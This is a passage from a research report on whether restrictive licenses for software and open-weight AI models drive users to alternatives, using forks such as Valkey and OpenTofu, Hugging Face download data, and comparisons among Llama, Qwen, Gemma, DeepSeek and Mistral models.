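The Apache Software Foundation, which oversees many widely used open source projects, at first accepted the clause as "clearly a joke". In 2016 it moved the license to its list of forbidden licenses. According to Black Duck, a company that reviews software licenses, the foundation worried that its users' lawyers might not get the joke and would advise against adoption. Black Duck also quotes a participant in a later debate about another eccentric license, who described the same concern as "the perception of risk by the more conservative of the user population". The most cautious users thus influenced what everyone received from Apache, including people who had no objection to the clause.

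Many other users probably never noticed the license. Fox (2012), writing for the software company Sonatype, said many people did not know it was among their dependencies, the outside components their programs rely on. Those who did know would have to pay a lawyer to evaluate it, which they would not have had to do with an ordinary MIT license.

Projects that objected to the clause could often find a substitute. In 2012, the project management tool Trac replaced its JSON component in less than two months. Crockford released a version of his code under the Apache license in 2006 so that an Apache project could use it, and Bourg (2014) suggests in *Bug#721072* that this led another library, JSON-lib, to drop the clause in 2009. These users switched to equivalent software, sometimes to the same code under different terms. None of these accounts describes anyone who stopped an evil use because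 of the license.

### The Hippocratic License

The Hippocratic License is a more serious attempt to restrict what software is used for. Coraline Ada Ehmke, a leading figure in the "ethical source" movement, created it to prevent uses that violate human rights. ScanCode LicenseDB's *Hippocratic License v2.1* grants broad permission to use the software if the use is consistent with human rights laws and principles.

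Its supporters report that hundreds of projects have adopted it, including the web animation library Animate.css and the mapping library react-leaflet. Jahanshahi and colleagues counted roughly 20 million software projects with a current license, so that number is tiny by comparison. *‘Ethical Source’*, a chapter in the researchers' handbook The Turing Way, describes adoption of ethical licenses as relatively limited.

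A few projects that adopted the license were widely used. When the testing tool VCR switched to version 2.0 in 2020, more than 15,000 code repositories depended on VCR, according to SonarSource. VCR's lead author wanted to stop people from using it for unethical purposes. The number of repositories shows how many projects the change could affect, but not how many stopped using VCR.

Lawyers had reasons to advise companies to avoid software under ethical licenses. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2020) warned that a business, especially a multinational one, would struggle to be sure it complied with many of these licenses. A company could breach the Hippocratic License by putting software covered by it in a tool for a customer accused of violating privacy rights. The firm also expected investors or buyers examining a company to raise questions about such software.

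Supporters of *The Hippocratic License* do not expect it to stop a determined abuser. According to the questions and answers published with it, the license can only create friction and make it more expensive for contractors, such as a software company that works for a government agency, to support abuses.

### When companies tightened their licenses

Commercial restrictions resemble a different practice in software, in which companies move projects from open source licenses to terms that limit competitors. In *The New Dynamics of Open Source*, Foster (2024) counted about 18 such projects since 2018. In some cases other people responded with a fork, an independent project that starts from a copy of the code. Foster compared contributors before and after three of the license changes, at the search engine Elasticsearch, the infrastructure tool Terraform and the database Redis.

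| Project | License change | Regular outside contributors, before → after | Fork |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Elasticsearch | Apache 2.0 to the Server Side Public License and Elastic License, February 2021 | 3 → 2 | OpenSearch |
| Terraform | Mozilla Public License to the Business Source License, August 2023 | 2 → 2 | OpenTofu |
| Redis | BSD to the Redis Source Available License and Server Side Public License, March 2024 | 12 → 0 | Valkey |

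The table counts people outside the company who made at least ten code changes to Elasticsearch, or at least five to Terraform or Redis. It covers the year before and the year after each license change, except that Redis has only six months afterward. All three companies wanted to make it harder for others, especially cloud providers, to profit from code that the companies had largely paid for.

Elastic and HashiCorp, the company behind Terraform, had few outside contributors to lose. Redis had many, and they made 54% of its code changes before it adopted a new license. Valkey, a fork of Redis, began eight days after Redis announced that license. In its first six months, Valkey had 29 regular contributors from ten companies, and 18 of those contributors had previously worked on Redis.

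A fork did not need the original programmers, however. OpenTofu had 31 regular contributors from 11 organizations in its first year, and none had contributed to Terraform. Employees of one company, Spacelift, wrote more than half of the added lines. Amazon, which sold Elasticsearch as a service, started OpenSearch so it could keep offering a similar service. Amazon's most active employees wrote 80% of the added lines in the first year, and 63% in the year before Amazon handed the project to the Linux Foundation in September 2024.

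Most of the people who built the forks worked for companies with a business reason to keep the software open. Ordinary users could then adopt the forks without writing any code. Foster has no figures on how many did, and suggests the size of each user base as a question for later research. More than 100 companies and 1,000 individuals supported the manifesto behind OpenTofu, but they did not necessarily switch to it. Foster also cites a RedMonk analysis that found no evidence that relicensing affected companies' financial results, so any loss of paying customers was probably not large.

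OpenSearch, OpenTofu and Valkey are also exceptions. Foster found only two other lasting forks of recently relicensed projects, and both came from the same decisions by Elastic and HashiCorp that led to OpenSearch and OpenTofu. Looking only at these three cases would lead us to overestimate how often a stricter license produces a rival.

Elastic returned to an open source license in August 2024, when it added the Affero GPL as an option alongside its other terms. The Affero GPL is a copyleft license that also covers software people use over a network. Redis made the same addition in May 2025. Neither company went back to a permissive license, and by then both forks were established.

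### How models differ from code

Switching models can be easier than switching software libraries. A program may call a library in hundreds of places, and replacing the library means rewriting each call. Someone who uses a model through a host may only have to select another one from a menu. Switching is harder for a company that has tuned its prompts and tests to one model, and hardest for a company that has fine-tuned the weights, because that training doesn't transfer to a different model.

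Building a replacement for an AI model is much harder than forking software. A software fork starts as a complete working copy, and a few dozen programmers can maintain it. People who have a model's weights can fine-tune them, but they can't produce the next generation without large amounts of data and computing power. Contractor and colleagues noted that GPT-3 reportedly cost more than $10 million to train and that very few organizations could train a similar model. Open AI research requires "people, data, and compute," according to the researcher Ben Recht (quoted in Kelkar 2026, *The open-weight AI movement can learn a lot from the history*), while software projects could often manage with people alone.

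Users who dislike a model's license will therefore usually move to a model that another developer has already released. If no comparable model exists, most will probably stay. They could also keep an older version with looser terms, as the forks did, but it will fall behind in capability unless someone trains a successor. A developer with a clear lead thus risks less by tightening its license than Redis did.

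Model developers also have less to lose from angry contributors. Redis depended on outsiders for over half of its code changes, while a company that trains a model does most of the work before releasing the weights. Outsiders' derivatives can make a model more popular, but the developer doesn't need them to finish the product.

Valkey started as a copy of Redis and initially worked the same way, whereas a replacement AI model has different training and may have stronger or weaker safeguards. Research on software can therefore help predict who leaves because of a license, but not whether the model they choose is more dangerous.

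### Predictions for AI models

These predictions are firmest for companies, and weakest for individuals and malicious users, whom the software research barely covers.

| User | Use restriction | Commercial restriction | Closest software evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large company with legal review | Some avoid the model, mainly over vague clauses | Negotiates or leaves if the terms apply to it | Apache's ban on the JSON license |
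| Company that sells access to models | Little response to clear clauses | Pays for a license or supports a permissive rival | Amazon and OpenSearch |
| Startup or small business | Mostly unaware of the terms | Little response while below any threshold | Unnoticed JSON licenses in dependencies |
| Maker of derivatives or tools | Prefers permissive models, to avoid passing on terms | The same preference, but stronger | Refusals by Debian and Fedora |
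| Individual user | Slight preference for permissive models | Almost no response | Subscriber counts on Freshmeat |
| Malicious user | Almost no response | Almost no response | No recorded case of deterrence |

Loosening the license on an existing model should increase its use modestly. Jahanshahi and colleagues found 10% higher odds for dependent software projects, which does not translate directly into downloads but is no reason to expect use to double. The increase should be clearest in derivatives and in tools that include the model, because their makers have to consider what their own users will accept.

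Tightening a license will probably drive away few existing users at first, because most will not read the new terms. Most of the users who leave will probably be companies that the terms target, and more are likely to leave if a comparable permissive model is already available.

A vague clause should deter more companies than a strict but clear one. A ban on "evil" troubled Apache because nobody could say what it covered, while a company can tell from its accounts whether it exceeds a revenue threshold.

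Users who leave will probably look for the closest equivalent under better terms, as the JSON users did. A business might choose another model from the same developer or a competitor's model of similar quality. Few of them will probably switch to a much less capable model, even if it has the most permissive license.

The share of users whom a license deters (d in the formula for displaced harm) should therefore be higher among cautious companies than among malicious users. Evidence that scammers abandoned a model because its developer added a use restriction would contradict this prediction, but none of the software studies looked for such behavior.

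## Download shares by license type and developer

If restrictive licenses push users toward permissively licensed models, those models should take a growing share of downloads. Two research projects have tracked downloads over several years using Hugging Face's records. Their results show which models gained share, but not who switched or why, because download totals don't track individual users' moves between models.

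### What a download count measures

Hugging Face counts requests for a model's files, whether they come from a person or a program. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) lists several ways the count can mislead.

Automated requests inflate download counts. Programmers often set up tests that run whenever they change their code, and each test may download a model again. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), vLLM, a program for running language models, downloads Meta's small OPT-125M for its tests, although few people use that model for anything else. Small models attract most of this traffic because they take little compute to load. Hugging Face found in August 2026, according to Wallstreetcn, that models with under 1 billion parameters had 83% of all-time downloads among models of known size, while those above 100 billion had 1%. Old models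 also stay among the most downloaded for years. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) reports that no model from 2026 was in the top 25.

Download counts also miss some use. A company can download a model once and copy it to a thousand machines. Cloud services often keep their own copies, and some users get their models from other sites, such as the Chinese platform ModelScope. People who use a model through a host may add nothing to its downloads. Xiaomi released MiMo-V2-Flash in December 2025, and by January the model processed 27.2% of the open-model text that Lambert and Brand tracked on the marketplace OpenRouter. Its Hugging Face downloads did not surge comparably.

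Repackaged copies make it harder to tell whose model people are using. Volunteers and companies often compress a model to fit on a smaller computer, or convert it to another file format, and publish the result under their own name. Three groups that do this, lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, had over 22% of downloads in the year to August 2025. If downloads are counted by publisher, these groups get the credit rather than original developers such as Meta or Alibaba.

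Download counts leave out closed services. Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cites Mozilla figures in which open models account for 20% of AI usage, measured by text processed, and 4% of revenue. If a company gave up Llama for a closed service because of the license, neither dataset would show where it went.

### How the two datasets differ

| | Longpre and colleagues | Lambert and Brand |
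|---|---|---|
| Models | 851,000 of all kinds | About 1,500 language models |
| Period | June 2020 to August 2025 | November 2023 to March 2026 |
| Downloads | 2.2 billion | 2.04 billion |
| Repeat downloads | At most one per user per day | All requests count |
| Main filter | Drops models with fewer than 200 downloads | Removes unusual spikes, but only in data up to July 2025 |
| License types | Recorded for 2,875 popular models | Not analyzed |

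Longpre and colleagues, some of whom work at Hugging Face, used the company's internal logs. They dropped the least-used models, leaving 851,000 of the 1.88 million on the site, which still had 97.6% of all downloads. Most of their rankings also count only downloads made within a year of a model's creation. Without that limit, old models that automated programs keep fetching dominate the results. A revised version of *Economies of Open Intelligence* repeats the analysis with a six-month limit and finds the same broad trends. However, both limits exclude downloads by people who deliberately keep using a two-year-old Llama model.

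To get reliable license data, the researchers hired people to read the documentation of 2,875 models. They chose the 200 most downloaded models in each week of the study, which together had 49.6% of all downloads. They recorded each license as it stood when they collected the data, so if a developer had loosened a license by then, the model's earlier downloads may count under the looser terms. The data doesn't include models that their publishers had deleted.

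Lambert and Brand left out image generators and models that only classify or search text. These can dominate download totals but have little to do with the competition between Llama and Qwen. Hugging Face gave the researchers historical data for six leading developers, and since July 2025 their own program has recorded totals every day. Because they removed spikes only from the historical data, some of the later growth may be automated traffic. This could favor Qwen, which has many small models of the kind programmers use in tests.

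Lambert and Brand argue that the other usage data they examined correlate strongly with downloads. If so, the broad trends are more reliable than the exact totals.

### Which licenses have the most downloads

Longpre and colleagues sort licenses into several types. "Open use" roughly matches permissive licenses, and "use policy" covers licenses that require users to follow an acceptable use policy. Attribution licenses require users to credit the developer. The revised paper gives these shares of downloads among the 2,875 models:

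| License type | Through 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Open use | 81.4% | 54.1% | 58.3% | 55.1% |
| Use policy | 0.0% | 14.5% | 9.7% | 9.7% |
| Attribution | 0.2% | 0.6% | 3.3% | 3.0% |
| No documented license | 17.3% | 29.5% | 27.7% | 31.2% |

The paper's license chart caption and its table appear to conflict. According to the caption, open use licenses are declining, "mainly replaced by licenses with Acceptable Usage Policies". In the table, however, the share for licenses with use policies fell by a third after 2023, while the open use share stayed near 55%.

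The two can be reconciled if the caption describes the change between 2022 and 2023, when open use fell by 27.3 percentage points, use policies gained 14.5 and models with no documented license gained 12.2. The caption does not describe what happened afterward. Even over the whole period, models with no documented license gained more than models with use policies (13.9 points against 9.7).

The later trend is clearer when undocumented models are excluded. Models with open-use licenses rose from 77% of the remaining downloads in 2023 to 80% in 2025, while those with use policies fell from 21% to 14%. This shift fits the critics' argument, but it is modest and may have little to do with licenses.

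One likely reason is that people were downloading different kinds of models. Image generators rose from 0.3% of downloads through 2022 to 27.9% in 2023, after the release of Stable Diffusion under a RAIL license. Many people who downloaded it wanted a new kind of tool and had not rejected an Apache-licensed alternative. By 2025, image generators had fallen to 23.0%, while text generators had risen from 11.0% to 20.3%. Models with use policies could therefore have lost share even if nobody had avoided a model because of its license.

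The table also has little information about commercial restrictions. It has no row for noncommercial licenses, but the four types listed add up to about 99% each year, so noncommercial licenses can't account for much more than 1%. The paper's text describes them as increasing, but this remainder barely changed. Licenses with revenue or user thresholds, such as Llama's, have no separate category either.

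Gated models accounted for 1.5% of downloads in 2023, 4.4% in 2024 and 3.6% in 2025. Their real reach is probably larger, because people can get repackaged copies from publishers who don't use a gate. One such copy, of the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, was among the ten most downloaded new models in the year to August 2025.

According to a more recent count on the company blog MoClaw, 71.5% of the 1,000 most-downloaded models in 2026 had permissive licenses. Chae and colleagues' figure for the top 500 was 61.4%, but the difference isn't evidence of a rise, because the two lists differ in length and the researchers may have classified licenses differently. Both counts include each model once, regardless of how many downloads it has.

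### American and Chinese shares

Before late 2022, models from Google, Meta and OpenAI together received between 40% and 60% of downloads. Among models less than a year old in August 2025, Longpre and colleagues attributed 17.1% of downloads to Chinese organizations and 15.8% to American ones. DeepSeek and Qwen alone accounted for about 14%. More than half of the downloads went to models from individual users and online groups with no clear home country.

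China has a much wider lead in another version of the same project's figures. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* reports 44.2% for China and 27.9% for the United States. These figures probably come from the project's public dashboard, which uses less precise data than the paper and does not remove repeat downloads in the same way. The Decoder lists 2.7 billion Chinese downloads, more than the 2.2 billion the paper counts for all countries combined over five years. The size of China's lead therefore depends on how downloads are counted.

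In Lambert and Brand's narrower set of language models, Chinese models passed American models in cumulative downloads in late July 2025. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads, American models had 723 million and European models had 163 million. A year earlier, the Chinese total had been 97 million and the American total 177 million. In its spring report, Hugging Face (2026) put the Chinese share of the past year's downloads at 41%.

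A model's country is only a rough guide to its license. TMTPost reported that most large Chinese models have fairly permissive licenses, so users who switch to Chinese models often get looser terms. But a model's publisher and its original developer can be in different countries. Wallstreetcn reports that most American releases above 100 billion parameters in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations of Chinese models, including compressed copies and versions modified for particular chips.

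### From Llama to Qwen and DeepSeek

The shift from Meta's Llama to Qwen and DeepSeek is the clearest case of permissively licensed models overtaking a restrictively licensed one. In September 2025, Qwen had 325.4 million cumulative downloads and Llama had 323.7 million. Six months later Qwen had 942.1 million, almost twice Llama's 476.0 million. DeepSeek had only 128.2 million in January 2026, but it led among models above 250 billion parameters, with 47% of their downloads.

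Developers who adapt models changed their preferences earlier. Llama's share of new derivatives peaked at 44% in August 2024 and fell to 11% by February 2026. Over roughly the same period, Qwen's share rose from 1% to 69%. Derivatives are a better sign of deliberate choice than downloads, because making one requires picking a model and modifying it. Based on the software research, licenses should also have their clearest effect on derivatives.

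Qwen's lead has continued to grow. Constellation Research quotes an August 2026 Hugging Face report that counted 151,448 Qwen derivatives, 4.7 times Llama's total, with about 180 to 210 more appearing each day. By the end of November the total had passed 170,000, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), a Chinese news account of Hugging Face's fall report. These totals depend on the definition of a derivative. The spring report gave 113,000 for Qwen, but more than 200,000 when it included every model with a Qwen tag.

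Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that its models had over 300,000 derivatives and more than 3 billion downloads in the six months to August. Lambert and Brand counted 153.6 million Qwen downloads in February 2026, a pace that would give less than 1 billion over six months. The Fortune article also gives Hugging Face's figures for downloads in 2026, which are 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta. Alibaba's total may include other sites or use a different way of counting, so comparing it with these figures doesn't show how far Qwen leads.

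OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to companies that host models, measures actual use by recording how many tokens (short pieces of text) each model reads and writes. It gave Lambert and Brand data on only the ten most used open models each month. Among those models, Meta's share of tokens peaked at 37.4% in January 2025 and fell to zero by August, when no Llama model made the top ten, though some customers may still have used Llama. DeepSeek's share reached 75.6% in June 2025. By January 2026 it had fallen to 31.1%, mostly because other Chinese developers had gained, and Chinese models as a group had 72.7%.

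In its September 2026 report, Mozilla found that the trend had continued. On August 3, DeepSeek overtook Google as the developer with the most weekly requests on OpenRouter, after Google had led for 51 weeks. In that month's ranking of open and closed models by use, eight of the top ten were open-weight, and seven of those eight were Chinese.

Longpre and colleagues rejected OpenRouter as a general measure because its users and selection of models are limited and it is skewed toward models that are hard to get through other services. OpenRouter data is also weak evidence of how users respond to licenses, because someone who picks a model from the menu may never see its license, which mainly affects the company that hosts the model.

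### Why the shift does not prove substitution

The license alone can't explain why Llama lost its lead, because Llama already had its use policy and user threshold when it was the most popular model to adapt. Still, the shift is what we would expect if users had left because of the license, which may have mattered more once they had a good alternative.

The lead had earlier shifted toward a more restrictive license. In December 2023, Mistral's models were the base for 57% of new derivatives, mainly because of Mistral 7B and Mixtral, both under Apache 2.0. Llama then took the lead despite its stricter terms. Lambert and Brand attribute Llama 3's success to its range of sizes and what they call its "permissive license". The license is not permissive by the usual definition, but their description suggests that many developers saw its terms as loose enough.

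Several other things changed while Qwen and DeepSeek were gaining users, and the most important may be capability. On Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models, the best Chinese open-weight model overtook the best American one in December 2024, just before Meta's share on OpenRouter began to fall. Lambert and Brand argue that even a small performance advantage can produce a large lead in adoption, because people tend to choose the best model available.

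Qwen also comes in more sizes. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about 75% of the downloads in Lambert and Brand's data, and Qwen has 44% of those. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models had 32.9 million downloads, slightly more than all models from OpenAI, NVIDIA, Mistral, Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu combined. A user who needed a model that would run on a laptop could have chosen Qwen without considering its license.

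Qwen also benefited from more frequent releases. Alibaba released new generations in September 2024, April 2025 and February 2026, while Meta released few models after Llama 4 in April 2025. Hugging Face's spring report found that interest in an open model lasts about six weeks on average and that developers who stop updating their models quickly lose share. Llama's decline may therefore be partly due to a lack of new models. Llama still accounted for about 10% of new derivatives, as did Google's Gemma, which also had a use policy at the time.

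Much of Qwen's growth probably came from new users and new uses. In the six months after Qwen overtook it, Llama gained about 152 million downloads, or roughly 25 million a month, while Qwen gained about 103 million a month. Because total downloads were growing so fast, Llama could lose share without losing many existing users. These figures therefore can't provide a diversion ratio.

The models with the loosest licenses aren't always the most popular. Kimi K3, which has a commercial restriction, attracted attention quickly in its first month, according to 凤凰网. The fall report measured that attention by "likes" on Hugging Face, which users can give without running the model.

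### Comparing models of similar size

Total downloads make small models look more successful than large ones, which far fewer people can run. Lambert and Brand created the Relative Adoption Metric (RAM) to compare models with others of similar size and age. They divide models into seven size classes and calculate a score at seven points, from 7 to 365 days after release:

**RAM = D / C₁₀**

D is the model's total downloads by that point. C₁₀ is the tenth-highest total that popular models in the same size class had reached at the same age. A score of 1 means the model matched the tenth-ranked one, and a score of 2 means it had twice as many downloads. Lambert and Brand use tenth place instead of an average because one extremely popular small model could raise the average about tenfold.

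OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, for example, had 21.5 million downloads 180 days after release. The tenth most downloaded model in its size class (100 to 250 billion parameters) had about 1.06 million, so GPT-OSS 120B scored 21.5 / 1.06, or about 20.3. DeepSeek OCR, a 3-billion-parameter model that reads text in images, had 21.4 million downloads at the same age. It scored 2.3 because the tenth most downloaded model in its class (1 to 5 billion parameters) had about 9.3 million.

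GPT-OSS 120B's high score also reflects weak competition among models of similar size. By May 2026 it had 37.8 million downloads, while the next most popular model in that group had 6.1 million. RAM uses the same download counts as other rankings, so automated requests and uncounted copies still affect it.

RAM makes licenses easier to compare because it accounts for model size and age, but it does not account for capability, brand or price. GPT-OSS 120B and DeepSeek V3.2 both have permissive licenses, yet after 90 days GPT-OSS 120B scored 21.68 and DeepSeek V3.2 scored 0.59.

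## Downloads before and after license changes

The clearest comparison is between downloads before and after a developer relicenses weights it has already published. Developers have done this a few times, but so soon after release that there was little download data from before the change. The license changes with the most data coincided with the release of a new model, which users might have wanted under any license.

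### Same weights, new license

In May 2023 the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in Abu Dhabi released the language model Falcon-40B. Its original license (TII, 2023) adapted Apache 2.0 but required commercial users to pay royalties. On May 31 TII dropped the royalties and adopted the standard Apache license. TII's *UAE's Falcon 40B is now Royalty Free* (2023) attributed the decision to "global demand for inclusive access to AI". The edit on Hugging Face (2023) changed only the license tag on the model's page.

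Microsoft did much the same with Phi-2, a small language model. The file history on Hugging Face shows that Microsoft uploaded a license on December 13, 2023 and replaced it on January 5, 2024. The first license allowed only noncommercial research, and the new one was the MIT license (Willison, 2024, *Microsoft Research relicense Phi-2 as MIT*). Willison thought the model "just got significantly more interesting".

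Nobody appears to have published download counts from before and after either change. Hugging Face displays only a running total for each model. *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (2025) therefore relied on daily totals recorded from September 2024 onward, too late to cover either change. The historical figures from Lambert and Brand cover Microsoft but not TII, and include no separate series for Phi-2. The most promising source is the weekly download history that Longpre and colleagues released.

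Even weekly counts would be hard to interpret. Falcon-40B was under its royalty license for about a week, and Phi-2 was under its noncommercial license for about three weeks, over Christmas. Two days before Falcon's license changed, TII's *UAE’s Falcon 40B Dominates Leaderboard* (2023) announced that the model ranked first on Hugging Face's leaderboard of open language models, news that would have attracted downloads under any license.

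Downloads of new models also tend to speed up during the first month. Among models with 1 to 5 billion parameters, Lambert and Brand put the tenth-highest download total at 24,000 after 7 days, 84,000 after 14 and 500,000 after 30. That is roughly 3,400 a day in the first week and 26,000 a day in the second half of the month. If Phi-2's daily downloads had risen sevenfold after Microsoft changed the model's license, that could have been ordinary growth.

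Despite its MIT license, Phi-2 was not among the ten most downloaded models of its size by May 2026. The tenth had 39.4 million downloads, and a Qwen model on the list with a noncommercial license had more than twice that number. After using the Apache license, TII released its larger Falcon 180B under another custom license, as Open Future's *Falcon 180B, open source AI and control over compute* pointed out.

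### One family, several licenses

Alibaba released its Qwen2.5 text models together in September 2024. Most have the Apache license, but the 3B model (3 billion parameters) has a research license that forbids commercial use, and the 72B model has the license with a threshold of 100 million users. *Latest open artifacts (#24)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) cites it as an example from a period when custom licenses were in fashion. Alibaba split the licenses for its Qwen2.5-VL models, which also process images, in the same way.

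The counts below are Lambert and Brand's for May 23, 2026. They cover the versions that Alibaba trained to follow instructions.

| Size | License | Text model | Vision model |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 0.5B | Apache 2.0 | 42.9M | — |
| 1.5B | Apache 2.0 | 175M | — |
| 3B | Noncommercial | 89.4M | 80M |
| 7B | Apache 2.0 | 133.8M | 64.6M |
| 14B | Apache 2.0 | 37.6M | — |
| 32B | Apache 2.0 | 22.2M | — |
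| 72B | User threshold | 6.7M | 6.1M |

The 1.5B and 7B models average about 154 million downloads. The 3B text model, which has a noncommercial license, has 42% fewer, which is consistent with the license putting people off.

Among the vision models, by contrast, the noncommercial 3B model has 24% more downloads than the Apache-licensed 7B model. The 3B model is the smallest in the vision series, so it probably attracts the laptop users and automated tests that the 1.5B model attracts among the text models. But size doesn't have a simple effect, since the 0.5B text model has less than half the downloads of the 3B text model despite its looser license. The 42% shortfall is therefore closer to an upper limit on the license's effect than an estimate of it.

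If the license caused the whole shortfall, users who rejected the 3B model could have switched to the next size up or down, which had the same developer, release date and general design. That would fit the prediction from software that people who leave look for the closest equivalent. Much of the substitution could therefore have stayed within one model family.

The 3B text model still had 89.4 million downloads under a license that bars business use without separate permission. Some of these downloads were for research or automated tests, and others may have come from companies that never read the license, but the counts don't separate them.

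The 72B text model's low total probably has more to do with hardware. Llama 3.1 70B is almost the same size and also has a user threshold, yet it had 21.6 million downloads, over three times as many.

Mistral has released larger models under both permissive and restrictive licenses. It released Mixtral 8x22B under Apache 2.0 in April 2024. Mistral Large followed in July, under a license that allows research and noncommercial use but requires businesses to buy separate rights. By May 2026, the instruction-following version of Mixtral 8x22B had 6.1 million downloads and the July version of Mistral Large had 5 million. An updated Mistral Large, released in November 2024 under the same restrictive terms, had 4.9 million.

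Most of the gap in downloads disappears after adjusting for the models' ages. Mixtral averaged about 240,000 downloads a month, the July Mistral Large 230,000 and the November version 270,000. Other differences between the models could also have affected downloads. Mistral Large was more capable, but Mixtral was cheaper to run because it uses only some of its parameters for each token. Businesses could also pay Mistral to use Mistral Large, so those deterred by the free license did not necessarily choose a different model.

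### Gemma's move to Apache 2.0

Google launched Gemma in February 2024 under custom terms with use restrictions. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) describes the fourth generation, released on April 2, 2026, as the first under Apache 2.0, and says developers will no longer have to "navigate prescriptive terms of service". In the launch announcement, also titled *Gemma 4*, Google presents the license change as a response to users, saying "You gave us feedback, and we listened." Some developers had evidently objected to the old terms, though Google did not say whether they had switched to other models.

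Google has announced enough milestones for Gemma to compare download rates. Total downloads grew from 100 million to over 300 million during 2025 (Google, *FunctionGemma*), reaching 200 million in early August (Lacombe and Kenealy, 2025, *Introducing Gemma 3 270M*). The total had passed 400 million when Gemma 4 came out. Gemma 4 alone had more than 150 million downloads by June 9 (Eisinger, 2026, *See what 3 builders are making with Gemma 4*), and the whole family had passed a billion by August 20 (Farabet and Lacombe, 2026, *Inside the Gemmaverse*).

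| Period | Models | Downloads | Average per month |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| February 2024 to April 2, 2026 | All Gemma, custom terms | 400M | 16M |
| Early August to mid-December 2025 | All Gemma, custom terms | 100M | 23M |
| Mid-December 2025 to April 2, 2026 | All Gemma, custom terms | 100M | 29M |
| April 2 to June 9, 2026 | Gemma 4 only, Apache 2.0 | 150M | 67M |
| April 2 to August 20, 2026 | All Gemma, old and new terms | 600M | 130M |

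These rates are approximate because Google announces round numbers after passing them. Gemma 4 gained downloads about four times as fast as earlier versions did on average, but that average is a poor baseline because the whole market was growing quickly.

Together, the models that Lambert and Brand tracked averaged about 73 million downloads a month from November 2023 to March 2026. In February 2026, models from Qwen and eight other developers had 225 million. A model family that kept the same market share would therefore have had about three times its long-term monthly average by then, even if its license had not changed.

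Gemma had been losing share before the license change. In the months just before it, Gemma models were downloaded 29 million times a month, less than twice the family's average. Gemma 4 was downloaded at more than twice that 29 million rate, not counting downloads of older versions. Market growth probably explains only part of this increase.

A new model generation can greatly increase downloads by itself. Qwen's monthly downloads rose 76% between December 2025 and February 2026, the month Alibaba released Qwen3.5. Gemma's rose more steeply, but from a much lower level.

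Gemma 4 was also a much better product than Gemma 3. At launch, its 31-billion-parameter model ranked third among open models on Arena, and its 26-billion-parameter model ranked sixth. It supported "function calling", which lets a model request an action from another program. In December 2025, Google had said this was developers' most common request since the release of one of its smallest Gemma models. Some people who started using Gemma in April may have been waiting for function calling rather than a new license.

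What Google counts is also unclear. TNW's *Google says Gemma has passed a billion downloads* notes that the company has not published its method, named the platforms or broken the total down by year. A Google engineer said only that the total leaves out Android and Chrome. Google's milestones imply about 700 million new Gemma downloads between mid-December and August 20. Yet Hugging Face counted 418 million downloads for all of Google's models in 2026 up to mid-August, according to *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026). Much of Google's total must come from other sites or a different way of counting.

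Lambert and Brand's lists suggest the same. On May 23, no Gemma 4 model was among the ten most downloaded in any size class, although the tenth model in the class of 10 to 50 billion parameters had only 15.5 million downloads. If Google added a new platform to its download count during 2026, the monthly download rate would have jumped without any new users.

The old terms may not have mattered much to some developers. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) looked at derivatives whose license differed from the original model's. When developers changed the license on a Gemma derivative, they most often switched to Apache 2.0 or MIT, although Google required them to give recipients a copy of its own agreement. An official move to Apache changed little for developers who had already labeled their models as Apache.

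On this evidence, the license change could explain anywhere from none to a sizable part of the increase in downloads. Separate monthly Hugging Face counts for Gemma 3, Gemma 4 and rival models of the same size would narrow that range, but they still wouldn't separate the effect of the license from the effect of Gemma 4 being a better model.

### DeepSeek's switch to MIT

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 under a license with use restrictions, and R1 the next month under the MIT license. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) gives this as an example of developers' uncertainty about such restrictions, which have no standard form and no court has tested. The two models are unusually similar for a comparison of downloads under different licenses, since both have 671 billion parameters and DeepSeek built R1 by further training the base version of V3.

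By May 2026, R1 had 24.8 million downloads and V3 had 16.5 million. But R1 was a reasoning model, trained to work through a problem before answering, and it performed nearly as well as the best closed models at the time. It also got much more news coverage around the world than V3 had. These differences could easily account for R1's 50% lead in downloads.

A later release makes the license seem even less important. In March 2025 DeepSeek published an improved version of V3, V3-0324, under the MIT license, so users who disliked the original's use restrictions could switch to a better model with looser terms. Yet by May 2026 V3-0324 had only 5.2 million downloads, less than a third of the original's total. The original came out three months earlier, and existing software may have kept downloading it automatically. Still, if users had a strong aversion to use restrictions, V3-0324 should have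 had more downloads relative to the original.

R1's license seems to have influenced other developers more than users. Brand and Lambert credit it with persuading many model makers, especially in China, to adopt MIT or Apache 2.0 during 2025. This gave people who disliked Llama's terms more permissively licensed alternatives, even if few of them had chosen R1 for its license.

### Llama 2 and Mistral 7B

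Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 with a use policy, a user threshold above which companies needed a separate license, and a requirement to request access before downloading. Mistral 7B, which is almost the same size as the smallest Llama 2, came out that September under Apache 2.0. By May 2026, the most downloaded instruction-following version of Mistral 7B had 58.7 million downloads, and a later version had 31.3 million. The base version of Llama 2 7B had 31.2 million, and the chat version was not among the ten most downloaded models of its size.

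Mistral's lead in new derivatives at the end of 2023 also fits the critics' argument, since developers had a close permissive alternative.

Mistral reported that Mistral 7B beat the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, a model almost twice its size, on every benchmark in its tests. A developer could therefore have switched from Llama 2 to Mistral 7B for quality alone, or to avoid Meta's approval process.

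Meta regained the lead with Llama 3 under similar terms, so a better model could make up for any downloads lost to the license. In May 2026, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was still the most downloaded model of its size, with 152.4 million downloads compared with 133.8 million for the Apache-licensed Qwen2.5 7B. Their monthly averages since release were almost the same, at about 6.9 million for Llama and 6.7 million for Qwen.

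### The dispute over Stable Diffusion 3

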